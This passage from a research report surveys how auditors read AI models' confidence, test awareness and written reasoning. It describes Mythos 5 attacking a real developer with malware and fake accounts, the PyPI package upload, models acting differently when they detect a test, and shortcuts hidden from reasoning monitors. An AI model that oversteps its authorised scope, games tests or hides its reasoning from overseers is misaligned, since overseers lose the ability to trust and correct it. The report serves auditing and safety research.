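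Kumaran's own tests included four models that reasoned in writing, and stated confidence predicted the choice to answer or abstain better than correctness in 15 of 16 comparisons. But the attempt to rule out the innocent explanation is weaker for these models because it relies on answer probability as a measure of correctness. Answer probability was available in seven comparisons, and stated confidence was the better measure in four of them.

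### When mistakes become expensive

A model that uses its confidence sensibly should abstain more when errors cost more. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining scores 0, then answering with confidence c earns c − λ(1 − c) on average. This is positive only if

c > λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

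In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models prompts with penalties ranging from 0.1 to 100. Whatever the penalty, the models answered almost everything, and their stated confidence stayed about the same. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

The table gives results for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The scores are scaled for the size of the penalty. The last column shows the results when the researchers ignored each model's decision and applied the formula to its stated confidence.

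| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Score with own decisions | Score with formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.499 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.580 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | 0.741 | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | 0.474 | −0.610 | −0.033 |

Wang and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. The results also suggest that the models' stated confidence was too high to support good decisions, whether the model or the formula made them. All ten models still scored below zero with the formula, so a program that abstained on every question would have beaten them. These were 2025 models on an unusually hard test, and newer models may be better calibrated.

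GPT-4o's willingness to abstain in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the prompt warned the model to be careful or gave it a threshold outright, whereas Wang and colleagues' models had to work out the threshold from the penalty. The models and questions also differed, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most. A company that wants a cautious medical chatbot would be safer setting the threshold itself, in software, and checking it against marked answers.

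### How training changes stated confidence

Language models first learn to predict text, and developers then train these base models to follow instructions. The second stage tends to make the models' confidence less well calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the two versions of six open models on multiple-choice questions. On average, instruction training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised the calibration error of answer probability by 0.13. Putting the questions in chat format added another 0.03 to the error. The increase in error varied widely between models. In chat format, it rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

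Stated confidence, given as a percentage, was less well calibrated than answer probability even before training, and training made it worse. Calibration errors ranged from 0.17 to 0.52 for base models and from 0.41 to 0.71 for trained models in chat format. The test was harsh because the researchers asked about all four options for each question, three of them wrong, so a model that agrees with every option will do very badly.

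The same answer also received a different rating depending on who had supposedly given it. When the prompt presented an answer as the model's own, stated percentages were 18 points higher on average than when it presented the answer as the user's. For ratings in words, the difference was 27 points. Attributing the answer to the user is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence. The difference is also further evidence against treating the stated number as the answer's chance of being right, since that chance is the same in both cases. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* used a prompt that presented the answer as the model's own, so its ratings may have been inflated.

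*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that instruction-trained models often state higher confidence, and that it differs more from the probabilities they compute. What developers reward may be part of the cause. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier research in which the models that score answers during training gave higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they were right. Rewarding only correct answers doesn't help either, because it leaves stated confidence without any training signal, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out.

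Newer methods add a reward for stating confidence accurately, using a proper scoring rule. A simple one penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Stating 100% gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30. Stating 70% gives 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, the lowest possible average. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes models with a rule of this type, so developers need to know which answers were right but don't have to supply the correct confidence for each one.

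Such training may mostly change how a model expresses its internal confidence signal, not the signal itself. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that after calibration training, a model stated low confidence in most of its wrong answers, and its analysis of activations suggests that the underlying signal was there before. Better-calibrated confidence helps users, but the reward depends on whether answers are right, not on whether the model will stick with them or abstain. The new confidence numbers could therefore predict abstention less well than the old ones, and an auditor would have to retest this after each round of training.

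### Reading confidence from activations instead

A developer with access to a model's activations can use a probe to estimate its confidence instead of relying on what it states. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that, for a model trained to forecast events, calibration error was 0.093 for stated confidence and 0.044 for a probe. Forecasts the model put at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those it put at 75% came true only 44% of the time. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), probes could also detect when a model was calculating from corrupted input, while its stated confidence mostly reflected whether the final answer looked plausible.

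The advantage depends on the questions, though. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared probes with readings from the model's output, such as the probability it gives the word "true" when asked whether an answer is correct. On three standard question sets, that probability ranked Qwen2-7B's answers about as well as the probe did, scoring 0.93 to 0.95 against the probe's 0.91 to 0.97. The probe was far better only on questions about common misconceptions, where the model tends to assert the popular wrong answer with confidence. There the probe scored 0.93 and the output probability 0.48.

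Training such a probe also requires answers marked right or wrong. A developer who has those could use them to relabel the model's stated confidence numbers, as Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma's, and remove most of the calibration error without using the activations. The case for a probe is therefore strongest where it ranks answers better than the model's stated confidence does, because relabelling can't improve the ranking.

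## A model's estimate of whether it is being tested

A language model can estimate whether it is being tested. Developers and regulators judge models largely by how they behave in tests, so they need models to behave the same way in use. A model that detects a test might hide bad behavior, or do something harmful because it infers that nobody can get hurt. In tests of ability, it might underperform on purpose or cheat, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues point out in *EvalDetectBench* (2026).

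A simple formula shows how misleading a test result can be:

measured rate = p × (rate when the model infers a test) + (1 − p) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it infers that it is being tested and 20% of the time otherwise. If it infers a test in 90% of test runs, its measured rate of misbehavior is 2.9%. In real use, where it infers a test only 1% of the time, it misbehaves 19.8% of the time. A successor with the same habits that recognizes 98% of tests would have a measured rate of 1.4%, and its developer might attribute the drop to better safety training.

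A model that infers someone is checking its conduct has a reason to behave well, but one that infers its surroundings are simulated may attack a target it would otherwise leave alone. An auditor therefore needs to know which of these inferences the model is making.

### Asking, counting remarks and probing

In an early systematic measurement, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked nine leading models which of 1,000 transcripts, collected from 61 sources, came from tests and which came from real use. The best ranking score was 0.83 overall, where 0.5 is guessing, and 0.95 for transcripts of agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. All nine models got the same five questions, which the researchers had chosen for how well and how cheaply they worked on GPT-4.1.

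Li and colleagues found that questions that work well on one model can do little better than guessing on another. They chose up to five questions for each of 12 models and scored each transcript by its share of "test" answers. On 746 transcripts, ranking scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

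Some of this ability may come from cues unrelated to testing. Every model rated real conversations as less test-like when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the assistant's side, and the writer's identity explained 11% of the variation in scores. A model could therefore do well by recognising who wrote a transcript, much as wording alone revealed users' ages in Chen and colleagues' conversations.

Asking a model whether it is being tested also puts the idea of a test into its input. Counting unprompted remarks about being tested in the model's written reasoning avoids this. According to Li and colleagues, the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's 2025 report on its tests of that model, shows the rate of such remarks rising from 20% to 80% during training.

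In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) counted how often newer models said their tool results were fabricated during simulated hacking exercises. GPT-6 Astra did so in 89% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24%, and the other six models in fewer than 10%. Models sometimes make such remarks about real work too. OpenAI's September 2026 system card addendum for GPT-6.1 Sol, which Järviniemi and colleagues cite, gives a rate of 0.76% for remarks about being in a simulation during the company's internal use.

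A model recognises tests at least as often as it remarks on them. Models that don't reason in writing comment on tests less than 1% of the time, but it isn't clear from their behaviour that they are unaware of being tested. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it acts as intended) in only 2% of the hacking runs. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers named alignment testing. The model may have suspected a test in some runs without saying so, but the question itself may also have prompted some of those answers.

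Probes can detect the estimate even when the model doesn't mention being tested. For example, researchers have used probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that this internal signal does not necessarily correlate with how often a model mentions tests, so an auditor can't infer one from the other.

### Steering the estimate

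Researchers test whether the estimate affects behaviour by steering it, often along the difference in average activations between test-like and ordinary prompts. Pushing against that direction during a test should make the model act more as it would in use. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic, working on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Hua and colleagues (2025) both changed safety-relevant behaviour by steering or removing directions related to test awareness. This is good evidence that something along those directions affects how models behave in tests.

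Researchers need controls to tell whether a direction that changes a model's behaviour represents its estimate of whether it is being tested. The basic control is a push of the same strength in a random direction, because any large edit can disrupt a model, as removing random directions did with BERT. If random pushes change behaviour as much as the test direction does, the test direction has no special connection to testing. A direction that passes this control might still represent another concept, such as suspicion or a wish to please, so researchers also need to try directions for related concepts.

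*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) compared two ways of steering GPT-OSS-20b, an open model. Pushing the model's activations along features related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, raised its test awareness about as much as pushing them along features related to scheming. An increase in test awareness after steering is therefore weak evidence about which concept the steering direction represents.

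In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, steering Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 models towards the test-like side of a direction also increased mentions of tests in their output. The size of the effect depended on the model, and strong steering degraded the text.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model built to reveal unspoken test awareness through a marker in its output. Adding a statement to the prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero on every data set, a larger effect than steering had. Telling the model that it was in deployment had much less effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under test. An auditor could tell a model that it is not being evaluated to see how it acts when it infers no test, but this works only as long as the model believes the statement.

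### The attack in July 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise in which models had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a small network. The models had internet access, and AISI had switched off some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 accounted for nine of these, out of its 43 runs.

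Constantin reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026) that the worst run began when the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution. After its permitted attempts failed, Mythos 5 noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a site where developers share code. It looked for a project the machine might download and chose one whose developers had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. AISI says no real harm resulted.

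Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", which suggests it estimated that they were part of the exercise. Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that in August UK AISI did not yet know how far the model believed it was in a fictional test. The institute's follow-up, announced in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), replayed the run to see whether that estimate explained the attack.

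### Replaying the run with more facts

On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced misleading words, such as "personas", in the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the model was on the live public internet, that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, and that the attack would have consequences for real people.

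The researchers used each edited summary in two kinds of replay. In some, the model resumed the task for up to 50 turns, while a simulator made up the tool results so that nothing reached the internet. In others, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the attack.

Mythos 5 needed about four clarifications before it said, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. They counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so the model may not have delivered malicious code in every replay they counted.

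Six of the seven models compared often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued it. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed clear evidence of a gap between what they said and what they did.

### What the model knew when it acted

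The replays are strong evidence that asking a model about an action is a poor way to predict whether it will take that action. The clarifications changed Mythos 5's stated judgement but not what it did, so an auditor who had only asked the questions would have expected it to stop.

The replays don't show that Mythos 5 had judged the maintainer to be real while it was attacking. It may never have considered the question until someone asked. Depending on the model, written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the replays in which the model attacked.

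Mythos 5 may also have reached a different conclusion while working. When Järviniemi and colleagues questioned it after each turn, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't explain this change, since another model that reviewed the tool results found that they counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 replays, and in favour of one in only a single replay. Mythos 5 also relied on bad arguments. For example, it cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers have such files. All 15 kinds of invalid argument that the researchers catalogued favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

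They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured conclusions that allow a task to continue, but they could not check this because they had no access to the training data.

Another explanation is that Mythos 5 may have followed an existing plan without considering whether the target was real, because the edited summary still described the attack so far and listed next steps for continuing it. Anthropic found evidence of this in a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for Python software. Researchers replayed moments near harmful actions and added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

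Momentum is a less likely explanation for another of Anthropic's results, from replays that began when Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan. Adding realistic details, such as genuine certificate information, raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test stayed at about 45%. When a line stated that the machine was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated way to do so. This suggests that Mythos 5 could change its behavior when told that a target was real, but often went ahead when the evidence was inconclusive.

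AISI's summary also stated that the model was on the live internet, but the attack continued. That statement was inside a long document full of attack plans, while Anthropic put its statement at the top of the latest tool result, before any harmful action. The position of the statement, the model's earlier actions or the type of attack could explain the different outcomes.

In a second model, an unreleased one from Anthropic, written statements about whether its situation was real strongly affected what it did next. The model had broken into other companies' systems while reasoning that the internet it could reach was a replica. It eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, it stopped in only 5.5% of cases. When the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it stopped every time. It never stopped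 after a statement that the internet was simulated, and it stopped 14% of the time after a neutral opening.

Anthropic also looked for unspoken doubt in Mythos 5's activations, using a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. Of 234 actions where the reasoning mentioned a simulation, 44 had a description suggesting that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's descriptions can include made-up details. A more direct test would copy activations from a replay in which Mythos 5 has just written that the maintainer is real into one where it is about to attack. If the attack stopped, a missing or different estimate probably caused the original attack. If it continued, the model may have had the right estimate and not used it.

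### Have newer models improved?

To see whether the July attack was an isolated case, Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models on them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
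|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The fall from Mythos 5 to Anthropic's later models is large, but the later models also suspected an alignment test much more often. The researchers say they can't tell how much of the fall comes from better alignment and how much from spotting the test. The later models may have improved, or they may be like the invented successor that scores 1.4% without any change in its habits. Steering them away from test awareness and rerunning the exercises would help separate the two explanations.

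GPT-6 Astra's 32% may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet, because it nearly always said, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.5 might have scored above 0% with an easier target, since it mostly held back when an attack seemed impractical.

### Would an explicit test estimate help?

A developer could make a model output a probability that it is in a test, and log it for every run. This would be easier to check than an age estimate because the developer knows which runs are tests. An overseer could also use the logged estimates to split the results by whether the model inferred a test. In the invented example, the 2.9% average would separate into 1% for runs where it did and 20% for the rest. The 20% would be the better guide to behaviour in use.

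Logging the model's probability that it is being tested only works if that number matches the estimate that affects its behaviour. Asking for the number at every step could make the model consider being tested when it otherwise wouldn't have. A separate model could compute the number instead, as ChatGPT's age model does for age, but the model doing the task might still form a different estimate. The logged probability could also depend on who the model expects to read it. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic's researchers described the question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise.

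An explicit estimate could also be used to excuse a model's harmful behaviour. Anthropic found that a monitor reading Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the PyPI attack, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. A monitor that relied on a logged "99% test" could make the same mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model says it is in a simulation. Under that rule, an overseer could use the estimate to interpret test results, but a high estimate would never justify an attack.

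### Training against remarks about tests

Penalising remarks about tests during training, to stop them complicating the results, would probably remove the remarks but leave much of the estimate intact. The input would still contain clues that the situation is a test, and the model could avoid the penalty just by not mentioning them, as with other penalties on written reasoning. The steering results also suggest that the internal signal influences the remarks, so suppressing the remarks would not necessarily change the signal.

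Mythos 5 already mentioned alignment testing far less often in its reasoning, unprompted, than when asked about it. Penalising these mentions in training could widen that gap and remove one of the few signs of test awareness that outsiders can read. A developer could check the effect by asking the model to sort tests from real use before and after the training, and by training a new probe to do the same each time. If the mentions disappeared but the model and the probes were as accurate as before, the model could still recognise tests.

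Making tests more realistic avoids this problem because it removes the clues instead of the remarks. Li and colleagues' method also measures how easily models recognise each test, so developers can use it to find and replace the most obvious ones. They would have to repeat the measurement for each new model, because newer models have been better at telling tests from real use.

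## Written reasoning that leaves out what decided the answer

Most leading language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor can treat this text as a series of stated estimates. For example, a model screening job applications might write that one candidate has strong experience and that another would struggle with the workload. The chain of thought is the easiest record of a model's estimates to read, because it is in ordinary language and needs no probe.

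Written reasoning can be unfaithful because it describes a method the model didn't use. It can also be unfaithful because it leaves out what decided the answer, even if every statement in it is true. This kind of omission is harder to catch because an auditor who checks each statement will find nothing wrong.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. The team built an approximate copy of the model from features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can often name, and followed how the features influenced each other.

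Two calculations ran side by side. In one, features for "about 36" and "about 60" activated a feature for a total of around 92. In the other, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activated something like a lookup table entry showing that such a sum ends in 5.

Neither calculation is enough alone. Suppose the rough one narrows the total to between 88 and 97, and the other gives a last digit of 5. Only 95 fits both. If the rough range were wider, say 85 to 99, both 85 and 95 would fit.

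When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is the method children learn at school, and it does give 95, but nothing in the circuit the researchers traced carries a 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to calculate internally without examples to follow.

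Claude gave this explanation after its answer, so it tests what the model can report about itself, much as a request for stated confidence does. If Claude had written out the carrying first, the written digits could have been part of the calculation. Reasoning written before an answer can still mislead. In another example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5 and round down, and mentioned that they had got 4 by hand. Claude can't work out this cosine in its head. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4. A reader would think Claude had calculated the 4 from the 0.8, but the tracing showed that it had got 0.8 by working backwards from the 4 in the question. The cosine is really about 0.755, so the right answer is 3.

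### Planted hints

Tracing a circuit takes a lot of work for a single answer. Researchers can run an easier test without access to activations. They ask a question once normally and once with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account of its reasoning would include the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added biasing cues to prompts for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the user said they thought a certain answer was right. In another, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was A. Accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the cue.

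The models changed their stated estimates to fit the answer. One question was whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence. Normally, the model wrote that Rooney is a footballer and that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football. When the examples in the prompt favoured "implausible", it wrote that the phrase was uncommon in football and that "eighteen" probably referred to a yard line in another sport.

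Developers had not trained those models to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who did not work on the TalkTuner dashboard, tested two models that had this training. They used six kinds of hint. Some were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, and others invited misconduct, such as a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

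The researchers looked only at cases where the model switched to the hinted option, and corrected for switches that would have happened anyway. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option 100 times and to each of the other wrong options 20 times. About 20 of the 100 switches were probably due to chance, which leaves 80 due to the hint. If the model mentions the hint in 20 cases, its disclosure rate is 20/80, or 25%.

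| Model | All hints | Hints inviting misconduct | Unauthorised access only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 20% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39% | 29% | 19% |

Longer reasoning was not more likely to disclose the hint. Claude wrote 2,064 tokens on average when it left the hint out and 1,439 when it disclosed it. It also disclosed hints less often on graduate-level science questions than on easier ones. A hard problem doesn't force a model to show its work when a hint is available, because the model can copy the professor's answer without reasoning about the chemistry.

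Yanda Chen and colleagues then trained a model in six settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. It learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of questions. In five of the six settings, it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

Later tests go beyond hints. *Monitoring Monitorability* includes tests that change something in a model's situation and check whether a reader of the reasoning can tell that the change mattered. It found frontier models generally, but not perfectly, readable in this way. Newer models may be less readable. OpenAI has reported a marked drop for GPT-6 Astra, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

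AISI has also found omissions where nobody had planted a hint. In its hacking tests, AISI counts breaking the rules of the exercise as cheating, and uses another language model to search the records for cases. The Decoder reports that the models rarely flagged their cheating in their written reasoning. When AISI asked them about it, they said it was wrong in fewer than half of the cases, and often described it as permitted. These tests are more realistic than tests with planted hints, but their results are harder to interpret. With a planted hint, researchers know that the hint changed the answer. In the hacking tests, a model that misread the rules might not mention cheating because it had not estimated that it was cheating.

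### Names on a CV

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found a similar omission in a task companies already give to language models. They had models read CVs and decide whom to interview, changing the candidates' names to suggest a different race or gender but keeping the qualifications the same.

A simple instruction not to discriminate removed most of the bias when the prompt was short and artificial. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, even with the instruction not to discriminate. The commercial models tested were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash,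 and the open ones included Gemma and Mistral models. Any bias that appeared favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The models could also infer race from a candidate's college when the name didn't indicate it.

The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this bias. Reading it is a weak check partly because the name may change only a minority of decisions. Suppose a model would interview 52 of 100 candidates under one set of names and 40 under another. The name must have decided at least 12 cases, but it may have made no difference in the other 88, where an explanation that mentions only experience and skills could be faithful. An auditor reading one explanation at a time can't tell which decisions depended on the name, because the candidate has the experience the model cites in either case. The bias shows up only when the auditor runs the same CV under both names.

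To reduce it, Karvonen and Marks edited the open models' activations. They found directions for race and gender using a simple synthetic data set, then gave every candidate the same neutral value along each direction:

new h = h − (h · v) v + m v

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and m is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averages 3 along the race direction and the other averages −1, every candidate's value is set to 1. Setting it to 0 would place every candidate closer to the second group's average.

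The written instruction couldn't close the gap, but the edit cut it to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in all of them, with little loss of general ability. This is good evidence that the direction influenced the decision, since flattening an unrelated direction wouldn't be expected to close the gap. The direction may include things correlated with race, such as an association with particular colleges, but those would still be factors that the models never mentioned.

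It is less clear why the models never mentioned race. Developers train models not to treat race as a reason for a decision, which may suppress the mention without removing the influence. Or the models may be unable to report the influence, as Claude apparently couldn't report how it added numbers. Either way, an employer that kept every explanation would still have no record of the decisive factor. The employer also couldn't make this edit to a commercial model itself, because that requires access to the model's activations.

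### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can also make reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut, also known as a reward hack, is a way of scoring well without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. The run was small and was not part of any released model.

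According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts grew in proportion to the signs of them in the solutions, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned at all fell only from about 89 to about 80, while the number it used without mentioning rose from about 11 to about 46. An auditor who counted words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

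An example with invented rewards shows the mechanism. Suppose a solution that passes the tests earns 1 point. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time, and a shortcut always passes. A grader deducts 1 point whenever it detects a shortcut. It detects every shortcut that the model writes about in reasoning the grader can read, but only 20% of the others. The table gives the average reward.

| What the model does | Grader reads reasoning and solution | Grader reads solution only |
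|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Reinforcement learning makes whatever earns more reward more common. When the grader reads the reasoning, attempts that happen to leave a shortcut unmentioned score better than those that mention it, so training reinforces the omission. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. When the grader reads only the solution, mentioning a shortcut doesn't lower the score, so the model has no reason to stop mentioning it.

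Google had a run much like the second case. Once the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, shortcut-related words appeared at a roughly constant rate throughout training. That comparison is the best evidence that penalizing the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, though it rests on one pair of runs. Neither column gets rid of the shortcuts, which would require the grader to catch more of them in the solutions. At a detection rate of 50%, an unmentioned shortcut would earn 0.5 on average, and an honest attempt would be the better choice.

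Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had already seen this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They penalised a coding model for writing about its intention to cheat, and it kept cheating without writing about it. Dragan and Popa cite the Gemini run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The company also accidentally measured how much information an auditor could lose if a developer does penalise it.

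### When a model needs to write things down

Written reasoning is still useful. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that it is most informative when a model can't do the task without it. This is because a transformer produces each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers, from first to last. A result that forms in a late layer can return to an early one only through the token the model writes. So a long calculation in which each step depends on the one before eventually has to go through the text.

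The hint experiments mostly used hints that require no calculation, such as "A professor thinks the answer is C." Suppose the hint were instead that the answer's position is 1 plus the remainder when 47 × 83 is divided by 4. The product is 3,901 and the remainder is 1, so the hinted answer is the second option, B. To use this hint, a model that can't do the calculation silently has to write it in its reasoning, where anyone can see it.

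In similar experiments by the evaluation group METR, described in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), models almost always disclosed that they were using hints when the hints were too complex to use without written reasoning. Emmons and colleagues (2025) came to a similar conclusion in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, where they distinguish reasoning that does part of the computation from reasoning that only justifies a result.

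An auditor can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing the reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut models' reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then let them answer. The answer usually changed on some tasks, so the models were using what they had written there, but it hardly ever changed on others. Auditors can check a concept score the same way, by overwriting it and seeing whether the output changes.

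The argument from necessity is convincing for tasks like planning a long cyberattack, and it is a good reason for developers to keep reading what their models write. It applies much less to the estimates that matter in hiring or child safety, because a model needs no long calculation to recognise a candidate's likely race from a name, or a child from a turn of phrase, and to lean towards "yes" as a result. Cywiński and colleagues' Gemma models, for example, could act on the user's gender without writing any reasoning about it. A model could write out all the difficult parts of a task and still let an unmentioned estimate settle a close decision.

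### Reasoning without writing

Models can also do increasingly difficult work without writing out their reasoning. AISI tested this with mathematics problems that models had to answer without written working. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested before got past about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are for a person, not measurements of how long the model takes. Solving a 40-minute problem still requires much more reasoning than noticing a hint.

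OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for the causes. One was better prediction of text during the first stage of training. The usual measure of this is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln P(actual next token))

A model's perplexity is 10 if it gives every correct next token a probability of 1 in 10, and 8 if it gives each a probability of 1 in 8. Models with lower perplexity after the first stage tended to be better at reasoning without writing. A likely reason is that people leave out most of their working when they write. To predict the "95" in a text that contains only "36 + 59 =", a model has to do the sum silently. Lindsey and colleagues found that the last-digit lookup also helped Claude predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995,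 although the citation contains no sum.

The trend is hard to avoid because developers also lower perplexity to get better models. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity is linked to worse monitorability, and calls on all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

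OpenAI found that some changes to a network's design improve silent reasoning. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which sends information through the same layers several times before it writes a token. The model can then keep working on a result from a late layer without writing it out as text, which weakens the premise of the argument from necessity.

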